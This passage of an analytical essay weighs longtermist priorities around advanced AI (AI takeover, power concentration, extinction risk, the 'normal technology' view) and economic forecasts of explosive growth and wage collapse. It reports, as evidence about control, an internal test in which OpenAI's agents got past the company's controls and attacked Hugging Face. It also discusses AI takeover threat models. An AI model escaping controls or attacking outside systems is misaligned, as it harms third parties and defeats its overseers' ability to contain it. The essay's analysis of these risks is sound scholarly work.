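Nobody can directly check whether these consequences matter about equally, but the way writers draw up their lists gives some reason to doubt it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts a development as a "grand challenge" if decisions about it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the gap between immediate extinction and a civilisation of perfectly moral people working together. A problem worth 0.1% and a problem worth 50% would both make the list. Such a low threshold should produce a long list whether or not the items matter equally.

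In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, addressed to a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, MacAskill names 16 areas in no particular order. He says they should not all get the same weight, so he isn't claiming that the areas matter about equally. He thinks the AI-related areas other than technical alignment and biological risks are together at least as important as those two. About 11 of the 16 fall into this group. If 11 areas together only match alignment and biological risks, each is on average an eleventh as important as that pair.

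An area of that size could still be the best place for one more person to work. If, to use invented figures, 1,000 people already work on the pair and only ten on the average neglected area, and if the value of an extra worker falls in proportion to the number already there, the extra person does about nine times as much good in the neglected area (100 divided by 11). MacAskill says that few people are preparing to enter most of these areas, but also that the areas can't yet absorb many newcomers. His position is therefore best read as advice about where to add effort, which doesn't require the consequences to matter equally.

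These consequences also overlap. An AI with a well-designed character could stop a coup, protect digital minds and help voters think, so adding the value of good AI character to the value of those three outcomes counts the same benefit twice. Of the four consequences above, the treatment of digital minds and the division of space describe what the future might be like, while AI character and collective reasoning are mostly ways of influencing those outcomes and others. That makes character and reasoning worth working on if nobody knows which outcome matters most, but it doesn't make them comparable to AI takeover or dictatorship in a ranking of consequences.

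The likelihood of AI takeover also matters a great deal. MacAskill concedes that someone who thinks takeover very probable may find his case weak, because almost nothing else would then be worth working on. He adds that several people who think takeover is much more likely than he does still agree, to varying degrees, that the other areas are important. Their position is consistent if the other areas are neglected enough, or if work on them also makes takeover less likely or less bad. MacAskill and Davidson argue that work on character does both.

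### Leaving the rest to later AI

A shorter version of MacAskill's list, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, drew a more radical objection from a reader. The reader argued that superintelligence will affect everything so completely that the only thing that matters is getting one that is friendly to you. A system that could do a century of research in a year would surely find better rules for space or digital minds than a few philosophers could today. On this view, most of the list is wasted effort and alignment comes first.

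But "friendly to you" doesn't specify who "you" are. A perfectly obedient system would design space law for whoever controlled it. MacAskill points out that the organisation that builds superintelligence must first decide whom the system obeys or which principles it follows, and for a time may be able to decide what happens to everyone else. The decision about whom or what the system follows has to come before anyone can ask it for help.

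Other choices may also come early. Forethought's *Our research* summarises MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that people cannot always leave these challenges to future AI. Companies may want their AI agents to be able to sign contracts long before any AI can be trusted to advise on what rights AI should have, and countries may establish claims on the Moon that later become a precedent for claims on other star systems.

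People also have to follow good advice for it to help. Researchers have known for decades about voting methods that represent people better than electing whoever gets the most first-choice votes, but hardly any major institution has adopted the best of them, because a new method would shift power away from those who benefit from the old one. Superintelligent advisers would face the same resistance, and the people they advise would also need time to change. Stefan Torges writes for Forethought that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." Someone could read every argument about digital minds in a week and still need years of living alongside such minds to take their interests seriously.

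The strength of these replies depends on the issue. Work done now matters most if people will make the decision before they have good AI advice and will be unable to reverse it afterwards. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments settle the status of digital minds too early, and a 10% chance that such a decision would stick. Early work could then make a permanent difference in 3% of cases. For space, suppose the chance of an early decision is only 5% but the chance that it would stick is 60%, which again gives 3%. I chose these numbers to show that early work can be equally likely to make a permanent difference on two issues for opposite reasons. In the other 97% of cases the objection still holds, because later and wiser advisers could do the work.

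This favours keeping decisions open over trying to get them right immediately. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless somebody renews them. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founding countries began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date is less useful if the first arrangement makes one party much stronger, because the others may no longer be able to refuse to renew it.

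## The view that other priorities come first

Some people accept that human-level AI would change the world enormously but still put something else first. They may think that preventing extinction from any cause does more good than improving a world that survives. They may doubt that anyone can steer a change this large, or expect ordinary institutions to cope with it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the long-run future is worth much less than most people in this debate assume.

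### Extinction as the one effect sure to last

Under Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophes include some that humanity would survive. As *Beyond Existential Risk* points out, people could live under a totalitarian world government that nobody ever escapes. A misaligned AI could also take over and keep some humans alive, much as people keep giant pandas. Someone who follows maxipok could therefore reasonably work on preventing AI takeover or power concentration.

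Ranking extinction above these other catastrophes takes a further argument, which Michelle Hutchinson gave in May 2026 in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* Longtermists, including Hutchinson, think that people in the far future matter morally and that we should try to help them. Hutchinson (2026) observed that many longtermists had turned from extinction towards dangers such as extreme power concentration, and that few had explained why in writing. Her intuition is that the effects of nearly everything people do fade, often within years and almost always over centuries or millennia. Extinction is an exception because nobody is left to reverse it. A dictatorship that collapsed after 1,000 years would destroy at most a thousandth of the value of a million good years, whereas extinction would destroy all of it.

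Someone convinced by this should work on preventing human extinction. Hutchinson thinks natural disasters are unlikely to kill everyone, because humanity could probably survive losing most of its population. A disease designed to kill is more worrying, especially if AI helps to design it, and she gives AI-enabled biological threats as an example of what to work on directly. She would also give misaligned AI more weight than people's misuse of AI, because a machine with alien goals might have no use for humans, whereas a human ruler usually has some.

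In a comment on her post, MacAskill replied that AI takeover isn't extinction in the relevant sense, because the AI would still settle the stars. In his view, AI safety is about who guides the future, and there will be a future either way. He also expects humans to survive most takeovers. Sustaining all of present civilisation takes about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few machines that cared slightly about people could easily spare enough. Another commenter thought there were compelling arguments that a takeover would most likely end in human extinction.

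If MacAskill is right about takeover, Hutchinson's argument favours work on engineered pandemics even more clearly. A pandemic that killed everyone before machines could sustain themselves would leave no civilisation of any kind. But MacAskill thinks this would probably not be permanent, because another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable. He gives a less than 1% chance that some event before 2100 will permanently stop Earth-originating life from spreading to the stars. He gives a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation, or somewhat less if people must be able to predict whether the change is good or bad.

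These are one person's guesses, but they illustrate the disagreement. At exactly 1% and 50%, events that change civilisation matter more in total if they raise or lower its value by more than 2% on average (0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01). That threshold is easy to meet if the changes last and people can tell in advance which ones to prevent, but Hutchinson doubts both conditions.

Ben Millwood, another commenter, questioned whether preventing extinction has a lasting effect. If people prevent extinction this decade and a different disaster kills everyone 50 years later, they have gained only 50 years. Preventing extinction has a huge long-run effect only if the danger is high now and will later become permanently low. People who expect this often point to space settlement, since no single disaster could easily reach every settlement. But Millwood noted that widely separated settlements might help ideas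 and social structures last in the same way.

Hutchinson had partly anticipated this. She wrote that it is easy to treat a chance that survival will last as a certainty, and a chance that values or governments will last as zero. She was inclined to give dangers other than extinction somewhat more priority than she once had, though she worried that she was partly following a fashion.

### Whether anyone can steer a change this large

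Hutchinson's doubt about predicting long-run effects also applies to AI in general. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wanted the Industrial Revolution to go well. Even if this man had known how much industry would change the world, it isn't clear that he could have done anything with a lasting and foreseeable effect on life today. Garfinkel thought the same was true of the people who first worked on electricity, steel or the wheel.

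He concluded that a technology's importance doesn't show that working on it is worthwhile. People also need leverage, which he described as finding something that could go one way or the other and would then stick, in a way they can foresee to be good or bad. In MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder's framework, the change must be contingent and persistent as well as significant. Foresight is an extra requirement, because someone who can make a permanent change but can't tell whether it will help has no reason to make it.

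Garfinkel applied this test to three reasons for working on AI. First, AI might make war more likely, but even a mid-sized war might have no effect that lasts for many generations. Second, early decisions about AI might become permanent, but he found few past decisions that had lasted even for centuries, apart from those that shaped the major religions. He added that it is hard to know which feature of the world to fix in place when everything around it will change. Third, an AI system might cause a catastrophe by accident. Published arguments for this risk usually involved a machine that suddenly became very capable and then received a goal, but in machine learning, developers generally choose the goal or feedback at the start, and the system becomes more capable as it trains.

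He still considered AI "head and shoulders above most areas", for two reasons. He thought no field offers high assurance of a long-term impact, but AI at least has plausible ways to achieve one. He also estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on AI safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. Hutchinson notes that many more people now work on alignment, so neglect is a weaker reason than it was.

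Another reply is that human-level AI may involve more decisions of the kind Garfinkel was looking for. Thousands of inventors and factory owners spread industrial machinery, and none of them chose its effects on society. By contrast, a handful of companies train the leading AI systems, and each decides what its systems will refuse to do. A better comparison is the drafting of the American constitution, which Garfinkel mentions as a possible case of lock-in. Its drafters in 1787 influenced how the country is governed today, although they could not have foreseen an industrial economy. This supports Garfinkel's point about foresight, but it also shows that a few people can have lasting influence at a time of great change.

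Garfinkel also warned about "justification drift", when a community stays interested in AI but keeps changing its reasons, which he thought could be a sign of motivated reasoning. The shift from extinction to power concentration that Hutchinson describes is an example. She gives several good reasons for it, including that AI systems understand people better than many researchers had expected, and that AI has advanced slowly enough for ambitious people to make plans but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. She also mentions causes unrelated to whether the new view is true, such as its appeal to people who find extinction implausible. The newer arguments may still be right, but longtermists' long interest in AI isn't independent evidence for them.

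### AI as an ordinary technology

New technologies, even ones as important as electricity, have usually taken a long time to transform economies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect the same of AI. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they expect AI to have large effects, but they reject the idea that it will become something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

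In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four steps: developers build a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt. They argue that every step takes time and that a better model doesn't make the later steps much faster. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks are obvious. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users were using them.

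Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, which gives companies, regulators and the public many chances to step in. They therefore want to make institutions more resilient instead of preparing for particular distant scenarios. They compare planning beyond the next stage of AI to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, though they don't claim that progress will eventually stop.

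Slow adoption does little by itself to change which consequences matter most in the long run, because it mainly postpones them. A delay would matter much more if people used it to prevent a takeover. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related complaint that "normal" is a misleading word if, as the post suggests, Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual progress over the next few decades towards systems that can replace people in much of what they do.

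Their claim about control matters more for the ranking. They think people can control AI without first solving the alignment problem, and that doing so needs no scientific breakthrough and doesn't seem particularly hard. If they are right, AI takeover is unlikely whether adoption is fast or slow. They point out that readers can accept their economic argument and reject their claim about control.

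*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, denies both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. The group's members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. A legal review on Jotwell sides with Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that society can control AI through its normal procedures even if the technology proves transformative.

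In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor still described their newsletter as analysing AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". They had written earlier that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, because it is about what happens after a capability exists. This is a fair defence of their economic argument, but not of their claim about control, because every failure of control is evidence against that claim.

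In July, OpenAI's agents got past the company's controls during an internal test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks arise at deployment and not during development. Defenders of that claim could reply that OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test, and that ordinary computer security should have stopped the agents. That may be true, but it would mean that the most important controls must already work inside AI companies before they release anything.

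Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. This limits how much even someone fairly confident in the view should discount the danger of takeover. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10% if the view is wrong and almost zero if it is right. Someone 80% sure of the view should still put the chance at about 2%, which is a fifth of what its opponents would estimate but well above zero.

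### A future worth less than it seems

Thorstad's argument is about how much value the long-run future holds. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that believing existential risk is very high makes it harder to defend the belief that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

He begins with a simple model from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The chance of extinction in each century is always r, and nothing has any value after extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

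V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying everything by (1 − r) gives the same series without its opening term, so (1 − r)V = V − v(1 − r). Solving for V gives

V = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose somebody removes all the risk in this century but none of the risk later. Humanity is then certain to gain v this century, and it begins the next century in the same position as today, with a future worth V ahead of it. The total rises from V to v + V, so removing this century's risk adds v.

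The answer doesn't depend on the level of risk, r. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel out. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%.

Bostrom valued a cut of one percentage point in existential risk at 10 million years of a billion-year future. In Thorstad's model, with a constant risk of 20% per century, the same cut this century is worth 0.01v/0.2 = 0.05v, or five years. The whole difference comes from their assumptions about later risks. Bostrom assumes humanity will last a billion years if it survives the present danger, while in Thorstad's model it has only about a one in five billion chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

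Thorstad shows that some more hopeful assumptions add little to the value of reducing risk while risk remains high. Suppose each century is more valuable than the last, so that the tenth is worth 100 times as much as the present one and the hundredth 10,000 times. Cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. If value didn't grow, but people could cut the risk by a tenth in every century, the gain would be only five ninths of the present century's value.

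The model also reduces the value of giving AI better goals or distributing power more fairly. Making every future century 1% better adds 1% of V, which is 0.04v if the risk is 20%. Thorstad suggests that his models should lower the value of other attempts to improve the long-run future, because nobody knows how long that future will last.

The main reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", and that the risk will fall to almost nothing once people learn to manage dangerous technology. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next century and reaching a safe future worth 999v. The gain is 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 16v. It rises to about 160v if the later risk is 0.01% a century, and to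 about 16,000v if that risk is one in a million.

Thorstad accepts this calculation but doubts that risk will fall far enough or soon enough. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead of two, and the later risk is 0.1%, the gain shrinks from 16v to 0.4v, because humanity will probably not survive that long. If new technology makes this century dangerous, more powerful technology could make later centuries worse.

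He examines several reasons for optimism. Humanity might become wiser, for instance by acting more as a single community. But two countries each contain more than 15% of the world's people. Even for a country with 5%, uniting the world would multiply the population its government cares about by only 20, whereas reducing risk from 20% to 0.01% means dividing it by 2,000. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, but each country would prefer others to pay.

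Space settlement would protect people from asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that it would soon protect them from engineered diseases or misaligned AI. People could carry a disease between planets, and a machine that could take over the Earth could presumably overpower a few colonists on Mars. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but he thinks building them will take many millennia.

In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example if a single authority used it to manage every other danger. He thinks this possibility raises too many questions for a single paper. If AI did end the time of perils, the arrival of human-level AI would also determine who or what governed a very long and safe future. The machines' goals and the distribution of power would then matter as much as the people who prioritize them believe.

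Another reply relies on uncertainty. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Suppose someone is 99% sure that risk will stay at 20%, but allows a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in the more likely case and 16,000v in the other, so its expected value is about 160v.

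So Thorstad has to show that the time of perils is extremely improbable, not just doubtful, or give a reason why unlikely but enormous gains shouldn't decide what people do. Some philosophers object to choices that depend on tiny probabilities of vast rewards. But 1% is hardly tiny, since people routinely buy insurance against less likely events.

### Present harms and global health

Some people reach a similar conclusion without Thorstad's model. Some of them may think that benefits count for less the later they come, though many philosophers reject this. Others want evidence that an action works, which nobody can have for effects a million years away. Both groups have reason to prefer helping people now, for example by preventing malaria or reducing poverty.

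Thorstad is sympathetic to the demand for evidence. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, he praised charities that prevent deaths from disease among young children and people who had warned about pandemics before COVID-19. But he thinks that without the claims about humanity's whole future, preventing malaria might do more good than preventing pandemics. On AI, he wants governments to deal with deepfake pornography, fraud and military uses. He believes lobbying about extinction provoked a backlash against AI regulation in general and made these problems harder to address.

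However, the case for work on pandemics doesn't depend on the far future. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a $100 million programme reduces the chance that a pandemic kills everyone in the next decade by a thousandth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, it prevents 80,000 deaths on average, at $1,250 each, before counting any smaller pandemics it prevents. If the programme is a hundred times less effective, each death prevented costs $125,000, and someone who cares mainly about people alive today would probably do better to spend the money on fighting malaria.

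## Whether growth would soar and wages would fall

Several of these rankings depend on two economic forecasts. One country could outgrow the rest of the world only if growth kept accelerating for long enough, and the owners of capital could receive nearly all income only if machines took over the work people now do for wages. Christiano ranked both changes as less important than the goals of machines, partly because he expected the changes to happen whatever anyone did. Many economists doubt they will happen soon, and some doubt they will happen at all.

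The dispute over output is mostly about explosive growth, meaning 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the world's recent rate. At 30%, output doubles in under three years and is nearly 14 times as large after ten.

### Three arguments for explosive growth

The best-known argument that growth would soar is that machines could do the research that makes them cheaper to run. Suppose a year of research halves the cost of running these machines. The same money then pays for twice as many, so the next halving takes six months and the one after that takes three. Christiano called this a stereotype and thought reality would be messier, but he expected diminishing returns to stop the process only once machines were far beyond human ability.

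The story assumes that each halving needs the same amount of research as the one before. If each needed one and a half times as much, twice as many machines would still finish it in three quarters of the time the previous one took, and progress would speed up. If each needed three times as much, it would take one and a half times as long, and progress would slow down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Machines could therefore take over all research without causing an explosion.

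Growth could also speed up because factories can produce machines much faster than families can raise workers. Trammell and Patel pointed out that extra capital has so far been of little use without more workers. If machines did the work and also built more machines, output could grow as fast as owners reinvested their returns.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts numbers on this. In his simplest model, the steady growth rate of the economy is

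growth = (a + h × n + c × p) / (1 − k − c)

Here a is the rate at which general technology improves (1% a year), n is population growth (1.5%), and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. If their price halves every two years, p is about 35%. The contributions of human labour, computers and all other capital to production are h (0.25), c (0.02) and k (0.5). With these values the economy grows by 4.3% a year. If computers can do everything people do, labour's 0.25 moves from h to c, and growth rises to about 45% a year.

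Most of the jump comes from falling computer prices, which now affect a much larger part of the economy. Replacing workers with machines that never got cheaper or better would do far less. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that the growth rate of an economy run entirely by capital is its saving rate times the output per unit of capital, minus the rate at which capital wears out. If, for example, people save 20% of output, the capital stock is worth two and a half years of output, and 5% of it wears out each year, growth is 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. For explosive growth, automated capital would have to be several times as productive as today's, or people would have to save much more.

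Christiano's third argument was historical. About 10,000 years ago the world economy took more than 1,500 years to double. By the 17th century it took around 150 years, and in the 20th century around 15. Extending the trend from before 1950 gives an infinite population sometime in the 21st century. Christiano didn't trust the curve as a prediction, and he noted that growth had stopped accelerating in the previous 50 years or so. He concluded only that much faster growth shouldn't surprise anyone.

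Even this modest conclusion has weaknesses. Nobody recorded output 10,000 years ago, so the early doubling times are rough estimates. Trammell and Korinek point out that output per person in the United States has grown at a nearly constant rate since about 1820. World growth kept rising partly because other countries industrialised later, which can raise the world average even if no leading country is accelerating. Hanson cites his own 1998 extrapolation, which gave a median prediction that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. This didn't happen, though he had stressed that the uncertainty was large.

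The cause of the earlier acceleration in growth matters more than the growth curve itself. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a pre-industrial economy in which extra output fed more people, who could have more ideas and so raise output again. This loop weakened once people in rich countries began having smaller families, because extra output no longer produced many extra people. Machines that can do human work would restore the loop, because owners can turn extra output into extra machines. The historical argument therefore depends on the arguments about research and capital, and holds only if they do.

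### The slowest steps

The main objection to all three arguments is that very fast machines will be held up by the slower steps that remain, which economists call weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that electric light, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in those years, and none seems to have changed the long-run rate. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

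A small model shows how they limit growth. Let x be the amount of work that machines can do and z the amount of all other work, and let output be

Y = 1/(0.9/x + 0.1/z)

If x and z both start at 1, output is 1. Raising x tenfold raises output to about 5.3, and raising it a hundredfold raises output to about 9.2. However large x becomes, output never exceeds 10 unless z grows too. Near that limit, the economy grows only as fast as z, so if z grows by 2% a year, the economy does too.

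The limit depends on how easily one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a general formula for the largest possible output, as a multiple of today's:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In this formula, s is the share of today's output that pays for the work machines take over. The small model has s = 0.9 and σ = 0.5.

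| Work that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid labour (a third of output) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nine tenths of output | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so in their view unlimited free software would add less than 1% to output. If σ is 1 or more, the gain in output has no limit.

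These figures hold the amount of other work fixed, but people who lose their jobs to machines could move into it. If labour is the only cost in the small model, a tenth of workers do the work that machines can't. If everyone else joins them, z rises tenfold and the limit on output rises from 10 to 100. An economy that reached this limit in 20 years would have grown by about 26% a year. Weak links would still end the boom, but only after two decades of nearly explosive growth.

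The limit disappears when machines can do the last tasks too. Doubling x and z together doubles output, and machines can keep building more of both. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this possibility in an earlier paper. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, bottlenecks may restrain growth, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti simulate how long that might take. If machines keep improving relative to people at the pace seen across American private business since 1950, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than without any acceleration. For the next 75 years, growth is almost the same whether or not people must always do some tasks. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10%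 by 2040. Income in the simulation then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person, though physical limits would stop actual growth before then.

The estimates behind these simulations are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in the past, and they call this measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines in private business improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

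Others think the simulations show growth rising too slowly. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than even the fast case assumes. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts.

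Part of this gap comes from asking about different periods. Weak links are a strong reason to expect modest growth while AI can do many tasks but not all, and a much weaker one after human-level AI, which would leave few human weak links. The remaining weak links would be things that intelligence can't quickly replace, such as land, energy, slow experiments, and laws that require a person to decide.

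### Wages and the labour share

The labour share is the part of total income that pays for human work, and it can fall while wages rise. Suppose an economy produces $100 and pays its workers $60. If output rises to $1,000 and the same workers earn $120, the labour share falls from 60% to 12%, but the average worker's pay doubles.

In Hanson's model, machines raise wages at first and lower them later. While machines do only a few jobs, they make the remaining human jobs more valuable, just as carriages once made horses more useful. Once a machine can do a person's job for less than the person earns, employers have no reason to pay more than the machine costs, so wages fall with the price of machines. If that price halves every two years, a salary of $40,000 falls to $1,250 in ten years. People could still become richer on average if they kept a constant fraction of the capital.

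Wages could recover if customers wanted some services only from humans. Hanson considers a case in which labour's weight in production falls from 0.25 to 0.05 rather than to zero, and output then doubles every 27 months. If the number of workers stayed the same, wages would immediately drop to a fifth of their old level but return to it in just over five years. The recovery would help people in general only if those services employed many of them.

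Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask how long a recovery in wages could last. They break jobs into small tasks and rank these by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. In their model, machines steadily become able to do more complex tasks. If human tasks have no maximum complexity, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and wages can rise forever, but if there is a maximum, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

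Wages can also collapse before machines do everything. As machines take over tasks, displaced workers compete for the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down. Investment tends to raise wages, because human work becomes more valuable when more machines do the automated tasks. If automation outpaces investment, so many people compete for so few tasks that labour is no longer scarce, and wages drop to the cost of renting a machine to do the same work.

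Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. With business as usual, wages and output keep rising at roughly the pace of the past century. With full automation within 20 years, or within five, growth is up to ten times faster, but wages collapse. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over a large group of tasks, perhaps most office work, but many other tasks are much harder to automate. Wages collapse in this scenario too, but recover once investment catches up. A fall in wages in the first few years would therefore be weak evidence about the long run, because it could be either permanent or a long slump.

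In a related model that the economist Pascual Restrepo published in 2025, as computing power grows, a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. That wage could be higher or lower than today's. Even if wages stayed constant, output growth of 30% a year would shrink a labour share of 60% to about 0.3% in 20 years. Workers do much worse in Hanson's model because he assumes that computers keep getting cheaper.

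A fall in labour's share of income is a safer forecast than a fall in wages, because it requires only that machines can replace people and that their number grows much faster than the workforce. For wages to fall, the machines must also be cheap compared with what people earn now, so wages may not fall if chips or energy stay scarce. But scarcity doesn't always protect workers. Korinek and Suh find that if machines can do all the work but some resource such as minerals is in fixed supply, growth can stop and wages can still collapse, because the income goes to whoever owns the resource.

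### Early evidence from research and business

The clearest measurements so far concern research on AI itself. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could speed up by itself, without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. They found that this happens if

r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the percentage by which training methods become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%, and e is how much one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research effort. The index combines many tests of AI into one score, which rises by an estimated 6.5 points when training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. Efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1. Each extra point must then make research at least 15% more productive.

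The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. If so, the gain per point is below 9%.

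They describe this as a rough calculation, and small changes to it can reverse the result. The 9% is an average, and the usefulness of AI has probably grown faster recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The value of r is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Their result is therefore a reason, but not a strong one, to doubt that AI progress already sustains its own acceleration.

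An acceleration in AI research might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at messier work. Even the acceleration in research could be brief. If training a model takes two steps and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. Local opposition can also slow progress. It stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

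Ordinary businesses report much smaller effects than AI companies do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. If productivity here means output per worker, these forecasts imply about 0.6% fewer employees. Executives may forecast such a fast-changing technology poorly, but they know whether they have already cut staff because of it.

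### What interest rates suggest

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. If investors expect explosive growth, interest rates should therefore rise before it arrives. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have used this idea to test whether financial markets expect transformative AI. They add that people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Low long-term interest rates would therefore suggest that investors expect neither outcome soon. Korinek lists rising interest rates among the signs that human-level AI may be approaching.

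The standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

interest rate = impatience + γ × growth

where γ, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With impatience of 1% a year and γ of 1.5, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 4%. Now suppose investors are certain that growth will be 2% for 20 years and 30% for the ten years after that. Growth then averages about 11%, and a 30-year bond should pay about 18% a year. Rich countries' governments borrow at nothing like that rate, so investors as a group are clearly not certain of an explosion within 30 years.

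The test is much less informative about an explosion that is possible but unlikely. A bond is worth most to its owner in the futures where growth stays slow and money is still scarce, so those futures largely determine its price. If investors give the explosion a 10% chance, the same formula implies an interest rate of about 4.3%, barely above the 4% they would accept if they had ruled it out. Changes in government debt or inflation risk could easily hide a difference that small. Even a 50% chance implies a rate of only about 6.3%.

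Investors could also be wrong. One reader of Christiano's essay argued that a bet on interest rates 30 years ahead locks up money for decades and gives almost no feedback, so bond prices mostly reflect the general opinion about growth. Another replied that most of the value of shares also comes from profits in the distant future, so if investors can't judge the distant future, they can't price shares either. That is a good argument about the overall level of share prices, but investors can be good at comparing two companies, whose results they see every few months, and still be bad at predicting an economy unlike any before it.

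### Findings that would confirm or refute the forecasts

Another decade of 2% growth would be strong evidence against the forecast of explosive growth if machines could by then do nearly everything people do, in offices and outside them, and firms were free to use them. Slow growth alone would not refute the forecast, since human-level AI might be late. If machines could do only office work, Jones and Tonetti would expect slow growth. Growth above 6% in the early 2030s would fit their fast case, and growth of 30% before 2040 would mean that even their fast case was too slow.

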